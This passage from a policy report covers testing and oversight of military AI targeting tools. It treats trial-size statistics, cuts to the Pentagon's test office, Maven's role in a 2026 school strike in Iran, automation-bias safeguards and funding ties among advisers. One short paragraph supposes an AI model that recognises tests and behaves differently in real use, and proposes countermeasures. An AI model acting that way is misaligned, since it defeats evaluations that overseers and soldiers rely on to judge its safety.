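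| The agent uses a connection that nobody authorised | The system runs on a closed copy of the unit's network with some connections left open | No unauthorised attempt | The agent may draft requests but not send them |

The planted errors must be rare if crews are to trust the machine as they normally would, so a test needs many more identifications than errors. If testers make one answer in 50 wrong, they need 2,950 identifications to plant 59 errors.

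Officials can field a system even if it misses the pass mark. The document that approves fielding and the crews' instructions therefore need to state the conditions in which it did badly, or a unit may never learn that the detector failed under netting.

### How many trials are enough?

If a system works correctly in a fraction *p* of uses, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. To claim at least 99% reliability with 95% confidence, testers need enough trials that a system with exactly 99% reliability would get through them no more than 5% of the time:

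0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

Rounding up to a whole number, testers need 299 trials. Replacing 0.99 with 0.999 raises this to 2,995. The last column below assumes a team can run ten realistic trials a day.

| Reliability claimed with 95% confidence | Trials needed without a failure | Days of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 3 |
| 95% | 59 | 6 |
| 99% | 299 | 30 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 300 |

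Dividing three by the acceptable failure rate gives roughly the number of trials needed. Testing for a rate of one failure in 100 takes about 300 trials, and one in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

The 95% means that a system less reliable than claimed would pass such a test less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being as reliable as claimed.

A supplier also needs a system much more reliable than the 99% being claimed to be confident of passing. A system with a true reliability of 99.5% would get through 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time, and even one with 99.9% would fail about a quarter of such tests. Testers can support the same 99% claim by allowing one failure in 473 trials. The 99.9% system would then pass 92% of the time, but the test would take 17 more days. Testers have to choose this rule before they start, because the 5%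 limit no longer holds if they add trials only after seeing a failure.

Simulation can supply thousands of trials overnight, but those trials are evidence about performance in the field only to the extent that the simulator resembles it. Under US law, an operational test of a major programme can't rest on computer modelling or simulation alone. A sensible team could use the simulator to find the conditions in which the detector performs poorly, then test it in those conditions during its 30 days in the field.

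### Why a passing result expires

The calculation assumes that future uses will resemble the trials. Suppose a detector correctly identifies 99.9% of vehicles in the open and 90% of those under netting. If one vehicle in 20 on the test range was under netting, its overall reliability there was 99.4%. If the brigade moves to a front where half the vehicles are under netting, the same software is just under 95% reliable, and errors rise from about six per 1,000 vehicles to about 50.

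Setting a separate pass mark for each condition would reveal this danger in advance, but each condition would need its own 299 trials. Testing four combinations of terrain and concealment would take 120 days at the rate in the table. Testers who can't run that many trials have to choose which conditions matter most and restrict the system's use in the others.

A software update undermines the claim because the 299 successes came from the old version. Even a small change in training can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. The test team can run both versions on the same stored pictures and look for vehicles that only the old one got right. If they find none, a shorter field trial is justified, though the comparison can't show how crews will react to the new version. Retest clauses are useful only if the department has people to run these comparisons.

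Suppliers must not see the stored pictures, just as they must not see the data used in a test before purchase. In July 2026 NIST, the standards agency that houses the American centre, announced a platform that grades models on data that only NIST supplies (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

These calculations would also mislead testers if a model could tell a test from real use and behaved differently in each. More trials of the same kind wouldn't help, but testers could make the trials harder to recognise as tests, or check a random sample of the system's ordinary work after fielding.

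### The cuts at the Pentagon's testing office

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered a reorganisation of DOT&E. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that he cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. By January 2026 it had 45 authorised posts, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the audit that Congress requested. (GAO's table lists 89 posts before the cut rather than 126, perhaps because it omits units that closed.)

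The department closed its unit for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies and created new units for cyber and space. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, often outside their expertise. They also had less secure office space, and a work stoppage on a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months, according to the legislative news site Legis1.

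DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of the programmes removed had finished testing, and others had merged or been cancelled, so the cuts don't explain the whole drop.

The figure for rapid programmes is more worrying for AI. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts in the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route than usual for building prototypes or fielding systems. Congress had given DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its oversight of these efforts. Staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid tests that the law requires elsewhere. But there is no comparable count from before the cuts, and most of these efforts may have been missing from the list even then, because they fall outside DOT&E's formal mandate.

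Hegseth's order was meant to remove functions that were redundant or not required by statute. In his memo, he projected that the change would save $300 million a year and make the forces more lethal, ready and efficient. Most of the savings would have to come from contractor support, since 96 posts can't account for $300 million. In November 2025 he argued more broadly for speed: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

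This argument has some merit. The services still run their own operational tests, so a smaller DOT&E doesn't mean that nobody tests. An extra layer of review can also delay equipment that troops need. But the trade Hegseth describes works only if the extra risk stays in acquisition, where it costs money. If testers miss that a detector struggles to find targets under netting, the soldiers who use it bear the risk. The services also want to field their own programmes, which is why Congress created an independent office to check them.

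GAO concluded that the cuts made systems more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. It did not identify a fielded system where this had happened, and with fewer people looking, such a case might take longer to find. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier programmes. Until the law requires it, a researcher with a test for a rapidly purchased AI system should probably take it to the service's own test organisation, since DOT&E may not be following the programme.

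### Proposals for better testing and their cost in time

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Federation of American Scientists both want more systematic testing. CNAS's *Sharper* (2025) introduces a report by Josh Wallin, who calls for a technically grounded testing framework that covers all the military services and can change with the technology. He argues that AI needs such a framework because its decisions are hard to explain and depend heavily on its training data.

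The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the CDAO make suppliers take a common test before the department awards a contract. A team inside the CDAO would also attack each model as an enemy might. The department would store the results in a shared repository, continue testing systems in service, and measure how well people and AI work together. The memo proposes another $10 million in funding, equal to the American centre's yearly budget.

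The Federation's memo and the CNAS report both cover tests with people, and the memo borrows the report's example of a programme in which AI flew simulated air combat while expert test pilots could override it. The pilots often stepped in too early because they distrusted the AI's unfamiliar tactics. This problem is the opposite of automation bias, and a test of the software alone would not have revealed it.

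A common framework of the kind Wallin wants would take the longest to help any particular programme. Congress gave the department more than 17 months to write the one in section 1533. Once a common framework existed, each programme could save the time it now spends inventing its own test, if the framework contained usable methods rather than general principles.

Collecting and labelling good drone pictures for the Federation's test before purchase could take months, but a detector can then process thousands of them in hours, and the next buyer can use the same set. Tests with crews would add about 30 working days for each claim of 99% reliability, at ten trials a day. Testing in service would continue for as long as the system was in use. According to the memo, there is no consensus on how often to repeat it. It seems better to retest after an update or a move to new terrain than on a fixed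 date.

GAO has recommended involving testers while a programme is still planning its purchase, which might save time. This was one of 13 recommendations on the department's weapon-testing policies. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that FFRDCs act as independent assessors in the reviews under Executive Order 14409, because the NSA's director currently both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The paper accepts that another assessor would need time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have secure buildings, trained staff and defence contracts. With only 30 days available, the assessors would have to work alongside the agencies rather than after them. The Defense Department also sponsors the centres,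 which would limit their independence. One of the organisations the paper names, the Institute for Defense Analyses, manages the test data that DOT&E relies on. The disruption in 2025 shows how quickly a contract dispute or an order from above can interrupt such work.

If the department can make only one of these reforms soon, the test before purchase looks like the best choice. It delays a contract by days once the pictures exist, and it can rule out a weak detector before crews spend a month testing it. Any system that helps to choose targets would still need the month of testing with crews.

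## Reaching commanders and operators who use AI

After a system passes its trials, it goes to units that the testers never met. The influences in the table below shape how those units use it. Different people control them, and most of these influences can change faster than a directive or a contract.

| What shapes use | How research can enter | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Training | An exercise in which the machine sometimes gives wrong answers | The service's school or training command; the unit's commander for local training |
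| Standing procedures | A step in the checklist that a targeting team follows | The commander, usually on the staff's advice |
| Commander's guidance | A short briefing on one failure and an order that would limit it | The commander |
| Legal advice | Evidence of how often the system mistakes civilian objects for military ones | The command's lawyer gives the advice; the commander decides |
| Limits in the software | A warning, a forced pause or a blocked function | The programme office and the supplier |
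| Reviews after action | Standard questions about what the machine showed and what people did with it | The commander who orders the review; higher headquarters, before other units can see it |

Some of these changes are very small. Under US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, target vetting (an extra check on the intelligence behind a target) is optional. A commander could make it compulsory with one order.

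Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the department is supposed to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release under its January 2026 strategy. A training course about one model's mistakes could therefore be out of date before most operators take it. It seems better to teach habits that suit any model, such as checking the date of an image. Kane and Chaudhry also warn that operators may stop using a model if nobody can tell them how it fails.

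Lawyers may face the same problem as analysts. Maven uses Claude to draft legal justifications for strikes, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), and a lawyer who starts from an AI draft may overlook what it leaves out. Researchers could test this by planting errors in drafts. They would need senior lawyers to agree to the test, but The Intercept (2026) reports that Hegseth's Pentagon has fired the military's top lawyers.

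### How the XVIII Airborne Corps learned to use Maven

The XVIII Airborne Corps is a US Army formation that deploys at short notice. In 2020 its commander, General Michael Kurilla, told his staff he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps", according to C4ISRNET. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines what followed. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one of the corps' development exercises.

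The corps developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The exercises began with simple simulations and built up to live fire at practice targets. Soldiers practised the whole process of finding and identifying possible targets, ruling out unlawful ones, ranking the rest and assigning them to firing units. Company engineers worked beside them, teaching them the software and noting what frustrated them.

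The exercises fitted into a 90-day cycle of development, testing, feedback and release. The corps set goals for each cycle instead of fixed requirements, and sometimes gave several companies the same task to see whose product worked best. At least 21 software and AI companies took part.

Staff without Maven collect images, seek permission and match weapons to targets by hand. Maven uses an algorithm to highlight images for an analyst to review. The request then moves on screen to the person who approves the target, to the firing unit, and back to analysts who assess the damage. This process is how the corps' 20-person cell matched the far larger one from the Iraq war. Army leaders hope units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. A team of 20 working at that rate would have 72 seconds of staff time for each decision.

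The soldiers also learned when to distrust the software. One had at first dismissed it as something that didn't work. Later, operators switched off algorithms when they noticed a drop in accuracy, and when changing weather made one algorithm worse, they worked with its developers to improve it. An officer using the Dutch vehicle detector under netting should react the same way. But errors come to light in an exercise because somebody knows where the real targets are, and operators in a war may not learn that they were wrong.

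A researcher could have influenced this process through Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, the corps' AI fires officer, without involving a Pentagon committee. O'Callaghan set the goals for each cycle, so he could have added camouflaged vehicles or a school beside a barracks to the next exercise. However, Kurilla judged progress by the efficiency of targeting, and a team judged that way will tend to improve its speed. Probasco's study contains no error rates, partly because it wasn't appropriate to publish details of a working military system. The study is therefore good evidence that repeated exercises help a unit adopt AI, but not that the unit chose its targets more accurately.

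Kurilla later led US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, and used parts of Maven there. DefenseScoop reports that Army use of such systems has spread to platoons in some cases. Most of those users probably haven't had years of exercises with an engineer beside them.

### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Kane and Chaudhry, who cite the *Washington Post*. The day before the attack, the president had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Kane and Chaudhry count 13,000 US strikes in 38 days.

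On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. These figures come from *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg story that the Los Angeles Times carried. Other counts differ.

Officials have disclosed little about the incident. Republic World's *Minab Bloodshed* (2026) reported that Hegseth confirmed an investigation in March and said that US forces never target civilians. Admiral Brad Cooper, who now heads Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. In July the president said he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. Officials also stress that people, not Maven, decide on strikes. By late September the department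 had still not publicly accepted responsibility.

Most of the detail comes from Bloomberg's interviews with unnamed officials, some of whom worked on the investigation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Other people reviewed the building several times in later years, but nobody corrected the database. The site was still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it was entered into Maven, which listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Maven had cut the time needed to work on target lists from hours to a few minutes.

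The officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

These accounts deserve some weight because the officials took part in the inquiry and satellite images support what they said about the site's history. But officials can have reasons to blame a supplier or a budget cut, and outsiders can't check their accounts against the unpublished report.

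Other claims about the strike are speculation. The head of a Ukrainian drone company told Military Times that AI was not the main problem, but he had no inside knowledge. More than 120 House Democrats asked whether the military had used AI to identify the school as a target, and some readers may have taken the question as confirmation that it had. No public evidence shows that Claude or any other model selected the school.

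If Bloomberg's sources are right, people relied on software for a check it wasn't doing before the strike, and may have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the target was valid. Asking whether humans or AI caused the strike may therefore not help much.

### What an outside researcher could learn

Outsiders could learn a good deal about the building. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated it from the military base by 2017 and it had a soccer pitch and play markings by 2018. The school also had a website.

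The dates suggest that newer pictures might not have been enough. The *New York Times* reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery, which would date from about 2019, after the markings appeared. If those pictures were sharp enough, staff could have recognised a school in them. They seem to have lacked a reason to question the label.

Outsiders could not learn what Maven showed its operators, what Claude contributed or how many other targets had outdated labels. Without those facts, they cannot calculate the system's error rate or tell whether people working more slowly from the same database would have done better.

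Secrecy also limits studies of earlier wars. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm after it reached Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi says in the headline that harm increased, but the number of strikes that used Maven is classified, so comparing the years before and after can't separate its effect from other changes in the campaign.

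Shabibi also describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and a survivor said it killed two farm workers. The US military rejected his claim. If the survivor is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but nobody had established who was in it.

Since the school strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven now re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, but it can't correct the official databases. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the software had already caught some anomalies.

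Nobody has published how many errors the software missed. The new warnings also give staff more reason to trust a target without one, which could make a missed error more dangerous. The Maven office could measure how often the software misses errors by running it on several hundred sites that the office knows have changed use and counting how many it flags. An outside researcher could design that test without seeing any real targets.

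### Civilian-harm research and its reversal

The department once had a programme that grew partly out of commissioned research and might have raised questions about the school. In the NDAA for fiscal year 2020, Congress ordered an FFRDC to assess how the department deals with civilian casualties. RAND did the work with CNA, another non-profit research organisation. Their report, *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), drew on military records and interviews with more than 80 people.

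McNerney and colleagues found that the armed forces investigated incidents without learning much from them. Investigators recorded very different levels of detail, and people involved in an incident often never saw the results. Officials also dismissed some reports of casualties without consulting enough outside sources, although such sources had reported 58% of the civilian casualties that the department identified from 2015 to 2017. They recommended a standard report for each incident and a shared system for the data.

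RAND researchers finished their study in February 2021, but the department acted only in January 2022, when Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered an action plan and a civilian protection centre. Army Times (2022) presents the order as a response to the RAND study. The order also followed *New York Times* investigations and a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians. The study supplied ready-made remedies, but public pressure probably explains much of the timing. A second RAND study, on the battle for Raqqa in Syria, came out in March 2022. Military Times (2022) reported its conclusion that existing procedures did too little to prevent avoidable harm.

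The August 2022 action plan contained 133 actions under 11 objectives. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the department had mostly completed seven objectives by February 2025 and partly completed the other four. The department had hired specialists for the commands, issued a binding instruction and nearly finished the data system.

That month the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed major changes to the programme. The inspector general found that Hegseth had still not announced a decision by April 2026. But offices had stopped funding the data system, stopped holding steering committee meetings, and lost or reassigned many of the staff. In May 2025 the department also asked Congress to repeal a legal requirement behind the programme, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*.

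The programme had weaknesses. Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to assign lead offices for the actions. An official who wanted fewer layers of review could fairly have called it slow. Yet staff from the Joint Staff and combatant commands told the inspector general that losing the money and people reduced readiness and increased the risk to missions.

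Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to the Los Angeles Times, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Commanders had also chosen not to involve the specialists in planning. It's unclear whether a review would have identified the school. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) quotes current and former officials as saying that the policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year. That's plausible, but some of these officials had worked on the programme.

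Losing the data system also made later learning harder. On the day the inspector general's findings came out in May 2026, the US commander in the Iran war said he had no means to corroborate reported strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept noted that the abandoned system could have been used for that.

Congress requires the department to have a civilian-casualty policy and operate the protection centre, but officials could formally keep both parts of the programme while the staff left. Review by the specialists was routine but not compulsory. If it had been compulsory, Central Command would have had to keep enough people to do it or openly set the rule aside. A researcher who helps design such a programme should therefore ask for a required step in the targeting procedure as well as an office.

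### A procedure against automation bias

The findings on automation bias and the reports about Minab suggest a procedure that a targeting team could follow. The time limits are illustrative.

1. An analyst identifies the vehicle or building from the imagery and records an answer before seeing the machine's answer or the database label.
2. The screen then shows both, with the date of the newest image, the date when somebody last confirmed how people use the site, and any checks that the software has not made.
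3. A second analyst, who has seen none of these answers, identifies the target again if the first analyst disagrees with the machine or the label, or changed their answer after seeing them. The same applies if the newest image is over 90 days old, if nobody has confirmed a building's use within a year, or if the system never passed a test in these conditions.
4. If the analysts disagree or can't tell, only the commander may approve the target, with written reasons.
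5. The commander may skip the second check when forces are under attack, but not to meet a deadline that headquarters set.
6. The system logs its version, each answer and its time, the image dates, and who skipped any check.

The second analyst does not see the label because several people apparently reviewed the Minab building after 2019 without changing it. A commander could order most of this without anyone else's permission, but the programme office and the supplier would have to change the software to hide the label, list the missing checks and keep the log.

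The evidence for the individual steps is encouraging but comes from civilian settings. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that people relied less on bad AI advice about food when they had to make their own decision first, wait for the advice or ask for it. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so operators may try to work around them.

In simulated flying tasks, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (*Automation bias and errors*, 2000) found that training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow a wrong instruction, but no less likely to miss a problem that the machine hadn't flagged. Two people working together did no better than one, which is a reason to keep the second analyst separate. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (*Accountability and automation bias*, 2000) found fewer errors among people held accountable for accuracy or overall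 performance. This gives some support to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, who want a named, accountable person. None of these experiments tested the whole procedure or a military targeting team.

Commanders will object that the checks take time. If a second check takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes 167 hours of staff time. Two analysts on 12-hour shifts could do that in a week before a planned campaign, but a team making 1,000 decisions an hour could not. Getting fresh imagery may take much longer. Starting in 2017, US intelligence staff took more than a year to update critical information on several thousand targets in North Korea.

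Delay can also lead to deaths. A mobile missile launcher may fire or drive away before the second analyst has finished, which is why the procedure has an exception for forces under attack. The objection is much weaker for a building that has stood in one place for years. The XVIII Airborne Corps could measure the delay in its next exercise by giving two teams the same list of targets, including a few with outdated labels. One team would follow the procedure and the other would work as usual. The corps would then compare how long each team took and how many of the wrong targets it approved.

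## Advice, advocacy and independence

If the XVIII Airborne Corps ran that comparison of two targeting teams, its officers would probably ask the researcher who designed it what to do next. The researcher could explain the options and let the officers choose, or argue for the slower procedure. Officials need both kinds of help and need to know which kind they are getting.

### One finding, written two ways

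In *SERIES*, an online introduction to his book *The Honest Broker*, Pielke distinguishes honest brokers from issue advocates. An honest broker clarifies a decision-maker's options and sometimes adds to them, much as a travel website lists flights without choosing the destination. An issue advocate tries to narrow the options, often to one.

For the programme manager who must decide in March whether to accept a vehicle detector, a broker might write:

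> In a Dutch study, a detector scored 86.6 on vehicles in the open and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Retraining raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9. Your detector may do better or worse. You could accept it now for vehicles in the open only, delay for a month of trials under netting, pay the supplier to retrain it first, or reject it and keep relying on analysts. Accepting it now gives crews a tool soonest but doesn't help them find hidden vehicles.

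An advocate might write:

> I recommend not accepting the detector until it passes a trial under netting. A similar detector scored about 30 points lower on camouflaged vehicles. Avoiding an attack on our own troops is worth a month's delay.

In the last sentence, the advocate weighs delay against deaths, which the Dutch team did not measure. That's acceptable because the manager can see the judgment and disagree with it. Pielke considers advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, but he objects to the "stealth" advocate, who might write that the science shows the detector isn't ready, as though the study had settled how much risk an army should accept.

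Brokers also make judgments about which options to include. The first memo, for example, leaves out buying a rival's detector. Pielke thinks one person can seldom fill the broker's role, because everyone has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant, so he recommends committees. A manager with no committee and a March deadline could ask two people who disagree about the detector to write the list of options together.

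Pielke adds that brokers are sometimes unnecessary, for instance when advocacy groups together already cover the options. A broker is probably more useful to a programme manager, who may hear only from the supplier, than to Congress, which often hears from several sides.

### What US law allows

Federal contractors, including the organisations that run FFRDCs, can't legally charge the government for lobbying Congress on legislation. They can charge for presenting technical facts about their contract work when a legislator or committee asks. This rule covers only what the government pays for, so a parent organisation may have other money it can lawfully spend on lobbying.

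The Defense Department's supplement to the rule, *Lobbying and political activity costs*, also stops contractors from billing the department for analyses of the jobs that an unfinished weapon programme would bring to a state or congressional district. The Energy Department, which sponsors laboratories such as Sandia, lets its contractors give legislators expert advice in some circumstances. They must make clear that they aren't presenting the department's views, according to FindLaw's *Lobbying and political activity costs*.

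Many think tanks are charities, and the US tax agency, the IRS, can end a charity's tax exemption if lobbying becomes a substantial part of its work. Most charities can instead choose a fixed spending limit, which the IRS explains in *Measuring lobbying activity*. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its purposes and 15% of the next $500,000, with lower rates after that and a ceiling of $1 million. A think tank that spends $800,000 a year could spend up to $145,000 of that on lobbying. A private foundation must pay a tax on any lobbying.

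A message to a legislator generally counts as lobbying if it refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. Federal tax rules (eCFR) exempt nonpartisan analysis, which can still reach a conclusion if it presents the facts fully and fairly. A study that Pielke would call advocacy can therefore count as nonpartisan under these rules. Draft legal text that a charity sends to a senator would probably count as lobbying unless a committee had requested it in writing. Advice to the Pentagon about a directive doesn't count, because a directive isn't legislation.

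### Who pays for the advice

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The grant-maker gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, relayed that three senators who led on AI legislation each had a fellow, and that another senator's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. One of the three, Mike Rounds, later introduced the bill that became section 1535. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards distant risks and away from rules that would constrain companies now.

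Remco Zwetsloot runs the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places such fellows and received its first funding from Open Philanthropy. He said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and their hosts set the agenda, and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

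This is a good answer to the charge that donors told fellows what to do, and there is no public evidence that they did. But it doesn't address selection. A donor who thinks AI could be catastrophic doesn't need to instruct anyone if the programme attracts people who already agree. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views. That would weaken the selection effect, but outsiders can't easily measure it.

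The case of Senator Jim Banks shows the difficulty of tracing influence. He had a Horizon fellow in his office and introduced the Gain AI Act on chip sales. Many people worried about catastrophic AI risks favour keeping advanced chips from China, but so do many national security hawks with no connection to Open Philanthropy. Banks's office didn't respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill.

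Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $16 million in two gifts in 2023 for its president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describe the gifts. Open Philanthropy's donations helped pay for RAND's study of how to protect model weights, according to VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*. At the time, Matheny also sat on a trust that can choose some of Anthropic's directors, though the trust's members have no financial interest in the company. Security engineers can check much of the study without trusting its funders, but it's harder to know whether RAND would have chosen the subject without the gifts.

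Advisers who share a donor can also look more independent of one another than they are. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which published Rosen and Anderson-Samways's memo, got its early money through another group that Open Philanthropy had funded, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. A legislator who hears the same proposal from RAND and these two groups may treat this as three independent opinions. They could all be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among groups with different donors.

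Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. In 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer stands to profit personally, but the charity would have more to give away if Anthropic prospered.

Other funders have a more direct commercial interest. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how the philanthropic initiative of Eric Schmidt, who is heavily invested in AI companies, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. Schmidt also led the commission that drafted AI law for Congress. Investors can give sound advice, but they gain when the government buys more AI, so an official learns more from their support for a limit than from their support for a purchase. Similarly, a think tank that receives donations from a drone maker would be more persuasive if it recommended buying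 fewer drones than if it recommended buying more.

### Does military funding enlist researchers?

Widder, Gururaja and Suchman report in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) that Carnegie Mellon University gets 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department. They argue that such funding enlists academics in war even when the department calls the work basic research, meaning research without a particular use in mind.

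Widder and colleagues started with 46,175 calls for research proposals on a government website and narrowed them to 7,187 Defense Department documents from late 2007 to late 2023. They used software to search and group these, then read a selection closely. One fellowship offered money for "blue sky" research without specific applications, but required it to relate to long-term national security needs. In a call for research on laser sensing, the Army suggested that the results could support artillery targeting. Widder and colleagues describe a "one small problem" pattern, in which the department praises progress in military technology, names a remaining weakness and offers money to fix it.

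Much safety research fits that pattern uncomfortably well. In one call in their collection, the Air Force sought ways to train target recognition on synthetic data so that it would work on real targets. The Dutch team did something close to this when it painted artificial camouflage onto training photographs. A better detector may spare a friendly vehicle, but it also helps an army destroy more enemy ones, so the label "safety" offers little reassurance to a researcher who objects to that use.

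A call for proposals shows what the department hoped to fund, but not what researchers then did or whether the money changed their conclusions. Widder and colleagues call their analyses indicative rather than comprehensive. They also describe the enlistment as mutual, since researchers' ideas shape what the department asks for. A researcher could use that influence to get harder tests into the next call.

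The usual reply to this critique is that if informed researchers stay away, people who know less will decide. Simmons-Edler and colleagues urge researchers to take part despite the harms they see in military AI. Zwetsloot makes the related argument that a government without its own experts has to rely on companies. The reply is convincing when the ministry will make the decision anyway and has nobody who can judge a test report. It's much weaker when the system couldn't go ahead without the part the researcher would supply. Researchers should therefore ask what would happen to the programme if they turned the work down before they accept it.

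### Whose idea of "safe enough"?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) worry more about AI safety researchers who lower the military's standards than about researchers who serve the military. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have borrowed terms from safety engineering and loosened their meaning. One example is the safety case, which in older fields is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Unless a safety case specifies that use and an accepted level of risk, nobody can tell whether its evidence is sufficient.

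Khlaaf and West draw on the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who separated measuring a risk from deciding how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that technical experts in a democracy should measure the risk and leave the decision to others. Khlaaf and West say that AI developers now do both and justify looser limits by citing a race with China.

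Their division of labour is sound, but they blame technologists too much. The best-known recent argument for accepting "imperfect alignment" came from Hegseth, a Secretary of Defense and so the kind of official who is supposed to make such decisions. He did not say how much imperfection he would accept. Safety researchers can also help to fill gaps in established methods, such as the omission of camouflage from a specification.

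Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as a pass mark, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This conflicts with Senator Slotkin's proposal that AI used for force should make no more errors than trained operators. Suppose that 100 analysts and one model each misidentify 5% of vehicles. The analysts will make some different mistakes, so colleagues can catch them, but every copy of the model may fail on the same vehicle. The model can therefore be more dangerous even at the same error rate. However, a commander often has to choose between the model and the analysts, and ignoring how they compare could also lead to deaths. A contract could require the model to match people overall and set a fixed limit on its most dangerous errors.

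An adviser should report an error rate and its uncertainty, and let an accountable official decide whether the rate is low enough.

### When officials see an opponent

Some officials don't accept that research institutes are neutral. Senator Ted Cruz told RAND, in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), that it had played an outsized role in drafting President Biden's 2023 order on AI. He pointed out that the order included all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress. By his account, a RAND spokesperson had said only that RAND provided initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. Cruz also accused RAND of helping the administration to censor Americans on social media.

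Cruz's first complaint deserves an answer, because people who help to write a president's order are doing more than clarifying the options. His evidence for the second is thin. He cites government research contracts on misinformation and RAND papers that discuss content moderation, but neither shows that RAND censored anyone. RAND's closeness to one administration also didn't make its advice last, since President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

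The Defense Department's restrictions on think-tank events show how quickly officials can withdraw access. Advisers who need briefings or contract renewals could soften their writing for fear of losing them, even if nobody asks them to, and outsiders would see only the softened version.

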